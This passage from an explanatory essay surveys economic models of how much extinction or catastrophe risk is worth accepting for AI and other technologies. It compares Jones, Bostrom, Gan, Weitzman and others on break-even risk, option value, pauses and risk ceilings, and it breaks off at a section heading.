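At a yearly risk of 1%, the left side is 1% × 6 = 6%, which is below 10%, so people should start. At 2% it is 12%, so they should never start. The break-even yearly risk is 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%. The size of the population and the length of the future don't affect this rule. Extinction would take away every future year of life and growth would enrich every one, so a larger population or a longer future increases the harm and the benefit in the same proportion.

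Even at 1%, people should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the left side of the rule then reaches 10%. As they get richer, another 10% of consumption adds less to their well-being, and they would give up more consumption for an extra year of life.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion, which here applies to gambles with consumption, not with death tolls as in Kent's argument about colliders. A coefficient of 1 gives logarithmic ("log") utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With a coefficient of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling.

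| Yearly risk | Risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With log utility, consumption must grow 55-fold to raise the value of a year of life from six to ten. That takes 40 years, and with a 1% annual risk of extinction, the chance of surviving that long is about 67%. People with log utility should therefore accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold increase in consumption.

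With a coefficient of 2, well-being in Jones's model is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's US average. Life today is worth 7 − 1 = 6, and a life of unlimited wealth would be worth 7. Extinction would destroy 6 and growth can add at most 1, so people with these preferences stop after four and a half years. Even for an instant jump to unlimited wealth, they would accept at most a 1/7 chance of extinction, or about 14%. Under log utility, well-being has no ceiling, so any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds that "unappealing" and notes that economists mostly work with coefficients above 1.

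People would also disagree about the gamble. Jones bases the figure of six on the average American, but poor people have more to gain because extra consumption matters more to them.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In Jones's second model, the AI poses a single risk of extinction, at the moment people introduce it. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. If the AI raises growth to 10% and changes nothing else, people with a risk aversion of 2 should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. Unlimited wealth raises the cut-off only to 7.1%. That is half the 14% above, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway.

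If the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average, the cut-off rises from 4.9% to 29%. With a risk aversion of 3, it rises from 1.9% to 26.5%. Extra consumption adds less and less value, but in this model a second century of life is worth as much as the first, apart from a modest discount for distance in time. Longer life is the same kind of good that extinction destroys, so the ceiling on the value of consumption does not limit the benefit of longer life.

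Jones then reduced the discount on the future. This makes people more cautious if the AI brings only wealth. The cut-off for unlimited wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the discount disappears. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the cut-off rises to 91%. Jones explains this with a simpler case, in which the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles how long they live. The population doubles permanently, and someone who adds up the well-being of everyone who will ever live should accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to achieve that.

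The 91% depends on the strong assumption that without AI the death rate stays at 1% forever. If ordinary medicine halved it within a few centuries, later generations would lose little by going without AI. Houlden (2024), in a commentary also called *The AI Dilemma*, extended the model to include growth from other sources and the option of pausing to work on safety, and concluded that these weaken the case for accepting high risks. The substitute in the invented example had the same effect.

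### A much stricter planner

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask what risk of extinction a "benevolent social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who cares about everyone's welfare, would accept to get AI that does all economically valuable work better than people. They assume that such AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and they discount the future by 3% a year. With a risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. This limit rises to 45% with log utility (a risk aversion of 1) and falls to about 0.001% with a risk aversion of 2, thousands of times lower than Jones's cut-offs for the same coefficient.

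Most of this gap comes from the value of life. Jones uses data to value a year of life at six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead assume that life is worth nothing at bare subsistence and derive its value at higher consumption from the utility formula. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which at a risk aversion of 1.5 makes a year of life worth around 430 years of consumption. Few people behave as if life were worth that much. Replacing 430 with Jones's six, with nothing else changed, raises the tolerable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. The 0.28% figure is therefore weak evidence that a planner should refuse almost any risk, but Growiec and Prettner's broader finding that the answer depends heavily on risk aversion agrees with Jones.

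The discount rate also has an odd effect. The planner who refuses a 0.3% chance of immediate extinction would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI took over. At 3% a year, everything after that date counts for only about 0.3% of its full value. Anyone who thinks that people born in 200 years matter as much as people alive now will reject both this result and the discount rate that produces it.

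Growiec and Prettner themselves call applying these formulas to extinction "uncharted territory". Economists estimate risk aversion from how people respond to ordinary changes in income, but nobody has observed how people value a fifty-fold increase or the end of humanity.

### Paying to lower the risk

All these cut-offs hold the danger fixed, but developers can often reduce it by spending on safeguards. In the invented example, each percentage point of danger lowers the expected value by 9 units, so it is worth spending up to 45 units on safeguards that cut the danger from 10% to 5%. If they cost 20 units, building with safeguards has an expected value of 95 − 40 − 20 = +35, compared with +10 for building without them and 0 for never building. A calculation that compares only "build" and "never build" leaves out the best option, managed development.

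In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will develop AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of US output per person, which is about $85,000. Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back on economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

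What people should spend also depends on how well the spending works. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

As a cautious starting point, Jones supposes that spending 1% more lowers the risk by a hundredth of 1% (an effectiveness of 0.01), that the risk is 1%, and that the rest of a person's life is worth 180 years of consumption. This gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 2% of its income on reducing the risk. His main scenario is more optimistic and assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. Society should then spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. When Jones varied the assumptions at random, the average was above 8%.

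None of these figures gives any weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes in general, without relying on longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. They also argue that longtermist arguments would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation and that democratic governments could not act on such arguments.

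The effectiveness of safety spending is the least certain number in Jones's formula, and he finds that spending nothing is best in some scenarios where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner avoid the question by asking what it would be worth to remove the risk completely. Even with log utility, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to eliminate a 10% chance of immediate extinction. In an economy that grows by 30% a year, a cut of that size sets consumption back by only about seven years.

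### Bostrom's 97%

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves consumption out and counts years of life. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure aging and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, the launch raises life expectancy when

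(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%.

This is the break-even formula again, with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 20/60, or 33%.

Other writers have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because a person who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day. He is right that the alternative is not safe, but the 97% figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years, which is an assumption about what superintelligence could do for medicine.

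The sum also gives the thousandth year of life the same value as the next one. This implies that people should be indifferent to a coin toss that either doubles their remaining years or kills them immediately. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would take such a bet, and in later models he gives additional years less weight, using a typical figure from health economics. Someone with those preferences would want at least a 60% chance of survival before taking the bet. The same adjustment lowers the 97% only to about 93%, because 1,360 extra years are still worth far more than 40, even when heavily discounted.

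Life expectancy is an average over people as well as over outcomes. Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The sum therefore gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies and for a plan certain to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would approve of the plan, even though it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Jones's models have the same feature, and he concedes that many people regard extinction as worse than an equal individual risk of death, a view that would lower his cut-offs.

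People also differ in what they stand to gain. If superintelligence added 20 years to everyone's life, someone with five years left should accept a risk of death of up to 80%, but someone with 60 years left should accept only 25%. The same launch decision would apply to both. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off, who include many old and sick people, favors an earlier launch.

### Who was asked, and who is missing

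In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and he calls Bostrom's silence about consent "shockingly elitist". He also complains that Bostrom's paper measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He guesses that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster for the prospect of living to 1,000. That is only a guess, but the lack of consent is a real gap, because patients normally decide for themselves whether to have risky surgery, and here someone else would decide for eight billion people.

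Bostrom's calculation takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. An impersonal view also counts people who may exist later. Häggström finds Bostrom's choice surprising because his earlier work helped make the far future a subject of moral philosophy. He accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, which means promoting a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when criticized.

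Commenters raised similar objections in a LessWrong forum discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit argued that people alive now want their children to survive and flourish, so even an analysis limited to existing people should consider more than their own years of life. Another commenter thought that the choice of ethical framework had determined the answer in advance and that the rest was "fancy dress-up work". Others pointed to outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude, and to medical research as another way to extend life. One person defended the approach, arguing that falling birth rates and everyday politics show how little most people care about distant generations.

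Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He said it might be one of several ethical theories that share the decision in a "moral parliament", and that it was useful to work out what each theory implies separately. His earlier papers had done this for the impersonal view, which he thought was even further from how governments decide. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* states that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Bostrom writes in a note at the start of the forum version that he had planned an impersonal analysis too, but that it "might never get done".

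The accusation that Bostrom hid his assumption is unfair, since the subtitle refers to "Existing People" and the opening pages explain the restriction. Still, the restriction matters enormously. Kent's crude picture of the future, with ten billion people alive at any time for another billion years, contains 10^19 years of life, or about 1.25 billion for each person alive today. Suppose superintelligence gives 1,360 extra years to everyone now living but does nothing for later generations, who would be just as numerous without it. The break-even probability is then

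1,360 ÷ 1,250,000,000 ≈ 0.000001,

about one in a million instead of 97%.

But an impersonal view does not always favor caution. If later generations would also live 35 times as long, the gain grows along with the loss, and the cut-off returns to 97%. Jones's 91% has the same explanation. For someone who counts future people, the decision depends on whether refusing to build a technology now would permanently deprive them of its benefits or leave them able to build it later, when it might be safer.

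### Faster science and engineered viruses

Whether the benefits of science as a whole outweigh its harms also depends on how much future people count. Faster research makes people healthier and richer, but it may also help terrorists design deadly viruses. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Matt Clancy (2024) estimates that, before accounting for the new dangers, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good on average as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

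For dangers short of the collapse of civilization, the expected benefits of science easily exceed the expected harms. Clancy calculates that this holds as long as new technology adds fewer deaths each year than about 0.15% of the population, or some 12 million today. He takes his forecasts of those deaths from a tournament in which 170 people debated such risks over a period of months, many of them for dozens of hours. About half were subject experts and half were "superforecasters", people with a strong record in short-term forecasting. Their forecasts were well below Clancy's break-even level.

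Extinction is harder to judge because the two groups disagreed so much. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times higher than the superforecasters'. If the experts are right and the future is worth more than 100 years of humanity's current well-being, one version of his model implies that nobody should speed up science. People alive today have only about 40 years left on average, so the future is probably worth less than that on a person-affecting view, but it may be worth many times more on an impersonal view. If the superforecasters are right, speeding up science would be a mistake only if the long-run future had an extremely high value. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters.

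Even the pessimistic result is only a reason against accelerating science, which is much weaker than a reason to ban it. The result also shows that agreement on values would not settle the matter, since two people who value the future equally could still reach opposite verdicts if they trust different forecasters.

The table lists the assumptions that matter most in each calculation. Percentages are the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe.

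| Calculation | Original result | Changed assumption | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 11.1% | A substitute supplies 40 of the gain of 100 | 6.7% |
| Jones, 1% risk per year of use | 33% in total, with log utility | Risk aversion of 2 | 4% in total |
| Jones, single risk, risk aversion of 2 | 4.9% | People live twice as long | 29% |
| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion of 1.5 | 0.28% | Log utility | 45% |
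| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion of 1.5 | 0.28% | A year of life is worth six years of consumption | About 16% |
| Bostrom | 97% | People gain 20 years instead of 1,360 | 33% |
| Bostrom | 97% | Later generations count but do not benefit | About 1 in a million |
| Clancy | Speed up science, on the superforecasters' estimates | The experts' estimates, and a future worth over 100 years of current well-being | Do not speed it up |

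## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The calculations so far mostly compare building a technology with never building it. Developers can also wait, learn more about the danger, and then decide. Waiting delays the benefits but keeps both choices open, whereas nobody can undo a catastrophe. Economists have worked out how to calculate the value of keeping those choices open.

### What a test is worth

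In the invented example, building now has an expected value of +10. Suppose that waiting for one period lowers the gain from a safe technology from 100 to 90, because people go without it in the meantime, and that researchers use the time to test it. If the test is always right, developers will build the technology in the 90% of cases where it is safe and drop it in the rest. Waiting is then worth

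0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 0 = 81.

The loss of 800 has vanished from the sum, because nobody builds a technology that has failed the test.

Real tests make mistakes. If this one misses one danger in ten, there is a 1% chance that developers will build a dangerous technology. That adds an expected harm of 0.01 × 800 = 8, which lowers the expected value from 81 to 73. A test might also fail a safe technology, and people would then lose its benefit without avoiding any harm. If developers learn nothing from the test, they face the same risk as before for a smaller benefit. The expected value is then 81 − 80 = +1, and they should have built at once.

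| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now | +10 |
| Wait for a perfect test | +81 |
| Wait for a test that misses one danger in ten | +73 |
| Wait for a test that misses one danger in ten and fails half of all safe technologies | +32.5 |
| Wait and learn nothing | +1 |
| Never build | 0 |

Even a poor test can justify waiting. If the test never rejects a safe technology, waiting for it is better than building now unless it misses more than 89% of dangerous ones.

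Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced this way of thinking, and Claude Henry published the same idea independently that year. They were concerned with developing wild land, which is hard to undo and destroys something whose value people may not yet know. Analysts at the time usually replaced uncertain future benefits with their average and ignored the chance of learning more. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, says he had done this himself. In the example, an analyst who works this way values waiting at +1, while one who plans to act on a perfect test values it at 81. The difference of 80 is the quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open so that people can act on what they learn later. It is never negative, because people are free to ignore what they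 learn, and it does not depend on risk aversion. Fisher shows that it has the same mathematical form as the value of an option to postpone an investment.

Quasi-option value is easy to confuse with the overall advantage of waiting, which here is 81 − 10 = 71. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, trace a dispute in the literature to this mistake. If waiting cut the gain from 100 to 10, it would be worth 9 with a perfect test and 0 without one, since developers would then do better to give up. The quasi-option value would be 9, but building now, which is worth 10, would still be the better choice. In a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, Arrow and Fisher warned that an irreversible action may still be worth taking. Irreversibility counts against the action, whose benefits are then "balanced against costs in the usual way".

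### "Not yet" and "never"

According to the OECD, the usual cost-benefit rule needs this correction only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. Of these conditions, the opportunity to learn matters most for the choice between a moratorium and a prohibition. Keeping an option open has value only if someone may eventually use it, so irreversibility usually supports a moratorium rather than a prohibition.

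This is true even of a technology that is probably dangerous. If the chance of danger in the example were 50%, building now would be worth −350, never building would be worth 0, and waiting for a perfect test would be worth 0.5 × 90 = 45. A moratorium until the technology passes the test is therefore better than a prohibition, even though half of such technologies would fail.

Never building the technology is the best choice on expected value only if the probability of danger is above the break-even point and nobody can safely learn more. If the chance of danger is 10%, which is below that point, and no test is possible, the best choice is to build immediately.

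Testing may itself set off the catastrophe. Suppose that the chance of danger is 50% and that testing a dangerous version causes the full loss of 800 with probability *e*. Waiting for the test is then worth

45 − 0.5 × *e* × 800 = 45 − 400*e*,

which is negative if *e* is above about 11%. Beyond that point a prohibition is better than running the test. Mirror bacteria may be a case of this kind, because the most direct test of whether they would spread is to make some.

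Advocates of a prohibition on these grounds make a prediction about science as well as about the technology. Researchers who cannot safely test the technology may still learn about it from theory or from safer, related technologies, and someone may invent a safe test in thirty years. A prohibition that legislators can repeal preserves part of the option to develop the technology later.

### Exceptions to the irreversibility effect

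The irreversibility effect is the tendency for people who expect to learn more to avoid commitments they cannot undo. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proves that the effect always holds when the choice is all-or-nothing. Better information can raise the value of waiting, but it is useless to someone who has already committed. Anyone who would wait for the results of a weak test would therefore also wait for those of a stronger one, other things being equal.

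The effect of expecting better information is less predictable when choices come in degrees. In one of Epstein's models, a planner deciding how much farmland to pave for highways paves less now the more they expect to learn. In another, a person divides wealth between spending and saving before learning what return the savings will earn. The prospect of better information gives the person a reason to save more, because spending is irreversible. It also gives them a reason to spend more today, because they will be able to use their savings well and so will be more comfortable in the future. Epstein finds that the reason to spend is stronger when the person's risk aversion is above 1, the range that most economists consider realistic, and that the two reasons cancel out at exactly 1. A firm that must order machines before it learns the price of its product may likewise order more or fewer when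 it expects better information.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that genuine exceptions are few. They do not count the firm as one, because owning fewer machines does not always make it more flexible. Ordering few machines keeps a firm's options open if it can easily replace them with workers, but otherwise it can vary its output more if it has many. They show that the firm moves toward the more flexible position in both cases. They accept the savings example, but attribute it to people's wish for steady consumption from year to year rather than to risk aversion itself. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* confirms the savings exception and adds that the effect holds if information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, finds that some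 of the standard conclusions need changing when people can develop by degrees.

None of these exceptions affects a one-time decision about whether to build, like the one in the invented example, but they could matter for a technology that spreads gradually. A much more important exception arises when people can learn about a technology only by developing it.

### When people learn only by building

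Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, where information arrives whether or not development goes ahead, from dependent learning, where development itself produces the information. Botanists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants while the forest stands, but an oil company finds out whether there is oil off the California coast by drilling exploratory wells. When learning is dependent, the chance to learn is a reason to start developing, though perhaps only on a small scale. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was more common in environmental decisions, since the main unknown is usually what development would destroy.

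It is therefore crucial how much development it takes to learn whether a technology is dangerous. Suppose that waiting teaches nothing in the invented example, but a pilot project a tenth of the full size would reveal the danger. If gains and losses shrink with the size of the project, the pilot brings a gain of 10 or a loss of 80, for an expected value of 9 − 8 = +1. Developers can then go to full size if the technology is safe, which adds 81 to the expected value and brings the total to 82. But if a dangerous technology does its full damage at any size, as something that copies itself might, the total is 9 + 81 − 80 = +10, the same as building everything at once, so starting small helps only if a small version does less harm.

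David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described a more general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change or stop it easily, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, is a reason to slow the spread of a technology so that people have time to learn about its harms before it becomes hard to change.

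How far to slow down depends on how society learns about a technology's risks. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, contrasts two models. In one, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), society learns as time passes and should adopt the technology gradually. In the other, by Joshua Gans (2025), society learns from adoption itself, which is generally a reason to adopt faster.

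### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both learning by doing and learning by waiting. Learning by doing happens as developers scale the technology up, which is dangerous because nobody can scale it back down. Learning by waiting happens as time passes at a given scale, and its drawback is the delay. The two can also interact, for instance when a side effect appears only after a technology has been in wide use for years.

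In one model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period. The technology is either good or bad for society, and scaling it up increases the benefit or harm. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because it gains extra if the technology succeeds or bears only part of the harm if it fails. A regulator sets the rules without knowing how much more the firm will learn or exactly what it wants.

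Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. In each period the regulator sets a maximum scale for the technology, which it raises as the evidence allows. Up to that maximum, the firm pays nothing and is free to choose its scale. The regulator sets the maximum by working out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other rule, including a tax, has a better worst case than the speed limit. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, the best possible result is the one the regulator would get by steering the technology itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that. They prove that the speed limit always does at least that well, whatever the firm learns and however much it likes risk. When a risk-loving firm stays below the limit, it has usually learned something discouraging or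 wants to keep its options open. Society gains from this caution, because a risk that deters a risk-loving firm is also too large for society.

The second theorem is about whether the regulator will later want to change the rule it announced. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that has the best worst-case outcome and that the regulator never has a reason to replace. At no point could the regulator switch to another rule that would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some.

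These guarantees protect society if the regulator misjudges the firm, but not if it misjudges the technology. The right limit still depends on the chance of danger and the size of the harm, both of which were hard to estimate for colliders. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it, and how to enforce it. If the regulator's evidence does not yet justify any development, the limit starts at zero and works like a conditional moratorium.

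With hindsight, they also consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and developers had learned a great deal by building them. This is a fair example of learning by doing, but the record of past systems is weaker evidence about much more capable ones.

### People who die during the delay

Waiting can also do irreversible harm, because people who die before a life-saving technology arrives cannot be brought back. At today's 170,000 deaths a day, a one-year delay to a technology that could have prevented them all would result in about 62 million deaths. Anyone applying a rule such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's precautionary principle for irreversible harm therefore has to consider the irreversible harm from waiting as well as from developing the technology.

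Bostrom builds a model of this trade-off for superintelligence. It keeps the life expectancies from the earlier calculation, 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so about one person in 40 dies in each year of waiting. The chance that a launch kills everyone falls over time as safety research advances. If *p* is that chance, these assumptions imply that waiting is worthwhile as long as

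yearly fall in *p* > (1 − *p*)/40 − 1/1,400.

The first term on the right is the chance of dying during the year, multiplied by the chance that the launch would have succeeded. The second is a small credit for the time people live while they wait. When *p* is low, safety research has to remove about 2.4 percentage points of risk a year to justify further delay.

The table applies this rule to a launch that would have a 50% chance of killing everyone if it happened today.

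| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 1% | None | 50% |

Very fast progress in safety research favors an early launch because hardly any risk is left to remove after a year or two. Very slow progress also favors an early launch, because waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. If a 50% risk falls by a hundredth each year, waiting a year removes half a percentage point, while the deaths during that year are equivalent to about 1.2 points. Progress between these extremes justifies the longest delays. Bostrom also notes that if the initial risk is extremely high and safety research achieves next to nothing, the best choice is never to launch.

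Discounting the future by 3% a year makes the best launch date later, because the centuries of extra life count for less while the danger of dying soon counts almost in full. If life after a successful launch would also be much better than life now, discounting can instead make the best date earlier, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

Bostrom also assumes that safety research will speed up sharply once the system exists and later slow down. Until then, researchers can only study weaker systems, but afterwards they can study the system itself and use it to help with their work. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. When he adds safety tests, the best launch date depends on the results, with developers launching earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing,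 which is another example of quasi-option value. But the plan assumes that a finished system does no irreversible harm while researchers study it. For anyone who thinks the catastrophe could begin in the laboratory, a pause at that stage is too late.

A badly designed pause could also backfire. Bostrom warns that a pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it matters, and that developers elsewhere may continue anyway. If chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, AI could make a sudden and more dangerous leap when the pause ends. A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban, eliminating the option it was meant to preserve.

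All these results count only people alive today. A delay loses much less value on an impersonal view. If the future lasts a billion years, postponing the benefits by one year loses about a billionth of its value, so even a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of extinction would justify the wait, provided that humanity is safe in the meantime.

### A monthly risk ceiling with a deadline

Whether waiting is safe depends on the kind of risk. State risk grows with the time spent in a situation, and step risk comes from moving to a new one. Keeping thousands of nuclear weapons ready to fire is a state risk, because every year brings another chance of an accident or a war. Compton's fear in 1942 was about a step risk, since the danger came from the first explosion. Going slowly does not reduce a step risk unless people use the time to make the step safer, and it increases any state risk.

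*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses this distinction to examine proposals for slowing down AI. Gan considers an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. Operating a model creates state risk, and training a stronger one creates step risk. Safety research reduces both. A regulator promises that the risk of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, will never exceed a monthly ceiling. It also promises that no advance will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot take the lead.

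In Gan's main scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work. The risk ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or nearly 5% together. This ceiling is not strict, since the three companies would run a total risk of about 45% if they stayed exactly at it for a year.

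Even so, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet the ceiling without safety research. Researchers would have to halve its risk almost six times. If the company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, and the whole task would take 17.2 months. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least

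17.2 ÷ 30 = 0.57

times as productive as assumed. Below that, the ceiling and the deadline are incompatible under any rule. A regulator has to establish a lower bound on the productivity of safety research before it can promise both, and nobody has yet measured that productivity in terms of catastrophe risk.

A productivity of 0.57 is necessary but not sufficient, since the company also needs computing power to develop the models. Gan describes a policy that works from 0.69 upward. The company does only safety research for the first year, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Because its computing power quadruples during that year, it can repeat the schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest to continue safety research. At a productivity of 0.69, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% for full-speed development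 at the assumed productivity. The gap would be wider if both were compared at 0.69, because full-speed development is even more dangerous when safety research is less productive. Under the policy, customers get no service until development ends after 30 months, and they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

The 8% and the 75% come from a scenario, not from measurements. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and the year's lead over a rival from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The project also judges that strict oversight would lower the risk to about 40%. Gan treats such oversight as a 12-month pause and uses that judgment to derive the productivity of safety research. Other forecasts of the risk are much lower, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. Gan finds that a lower starting risk leaves the required productivity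 unchanged if the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion.

The policy also depends on whether safety research on early models still protects people from later ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as models advance, the policy keeps both promises only if safety research is more productive than Gan assumed, though Gan does not rule out that another policy could keep them with less productive research. The loss of early knowledge also affects when to pause, and Gan leans towards an earlier pause than Bostrom does. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause is most effective at the start, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Starting nine months later is better if half the early knowledge is lost and safety research also becomes three times as productive on the stronger models, as Bostrom's argument for a late pause would suggest. Even then, the later start only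 lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 27%.

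## When one extreme outcome decides the whole calculation

The invented example has so far had only one bad outcome, a loss of 800. Suppose instead that 1% of the dangerous cases cost 1,000,000, perhaps because nobody survives them. That outcome has a chance of 1% × 10%, or 1 in 1,000, and the expected value of building is now

90 − 0.099 × 800 − 0.001 × 1,000,000 ≈ −989.

Before the change, the sum was +10. The rare outcome now accounts for 1,000 units of expected harm, while everything else comes to about +11. Building the technology would be worthwhile only if the chance of the rare outcome were below about 1 in 100,000. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred about the chance of something so unlikely, so the verdict depends on the number they know least about.

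### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman proved in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that one extreme outcome can decide the whole calculation even when people have a lot of data. His "dismal theorem" combines a point about probability with a point about how economists value losses.

The tail of a probability distribution covers its most extreme outcomes. A tail is fat if the probability falls more slowly than exponentially as the outcomes get more extreme. Under the bell curve, which has thin tails, the chance of a result at least two standard deviations below average is about 2%, and the chance of one at least eight below is less than one in a quadrillion. Under a power law, a typical fat-tailed distribution, each doubling of the distance divides the probability by the same factor. If that factor is four, a 2% chance at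 two standard deviations falls only to about 0.1% at eight.

Weitzman supposes that consumption growth follows a bell curve of unknown width. Forecasters must estimate the width from past observations, and small samples rarely include extreme events, so the data cannot exclude a much wider curve. A careful forecaster therefore averages over all the possible widths. Each curve has a thin tail, but the few very wide ones add enough probability far from the center to give the average a fat tail. With ten observations, the chance of a result five standard deviations below average is about 1 in 3,700, compared with 1 in 3.5 million if the width were known. More data lowers the estimated chance of extreme results, but no finite amount makes the tail thin.

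The other half of the theorem concerns economists' usual utility formulas. Like those in Jones's models, they assume constant risk aversion, so an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman's bell curve describes the logarithm of consumption, so each step down divides consumption by about 2.7. With a risk aversion of 2, each step also multiplies the value of an extra unit by 7.4. With ten observations, the probability falls by only about 40% between the twentieth step and the twenty-first, so probability times value more than quadruples. This product keeps growing with each further step, so the sum over all the steps is infinite. People should then give up almost anything today for a small but certain addition to future consumption. If risk aversion is above 1, the expected loss of well-being is infinite too.

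Weitzman points out that the infinity is easy to remove. He sets a minimum level of consumption, below which civilization ends, and gives a finite value to preventing that. The answer then depends on the value chosen. If survival is worth 1,000 times current consumption, people with a risk aversion of 2 should give up 83% of their consumption to eliminate a 0.5% chance of civilization ending. If survival is worth 100 times current consumption, his rough figure for an individual life, the same formula gives 33%.

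Weitzman applied his argument mainly to global warming. Drawing on 22 published studies, and allowing for gases that warming soils might release, he estimated about a 5% chance that warming would eventually exceed 10°C and about a 1% chance that it would exceed 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", but thought it wrong to treat a small probability as zero just because the estimate is imprecise.

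### Which assumption to reject

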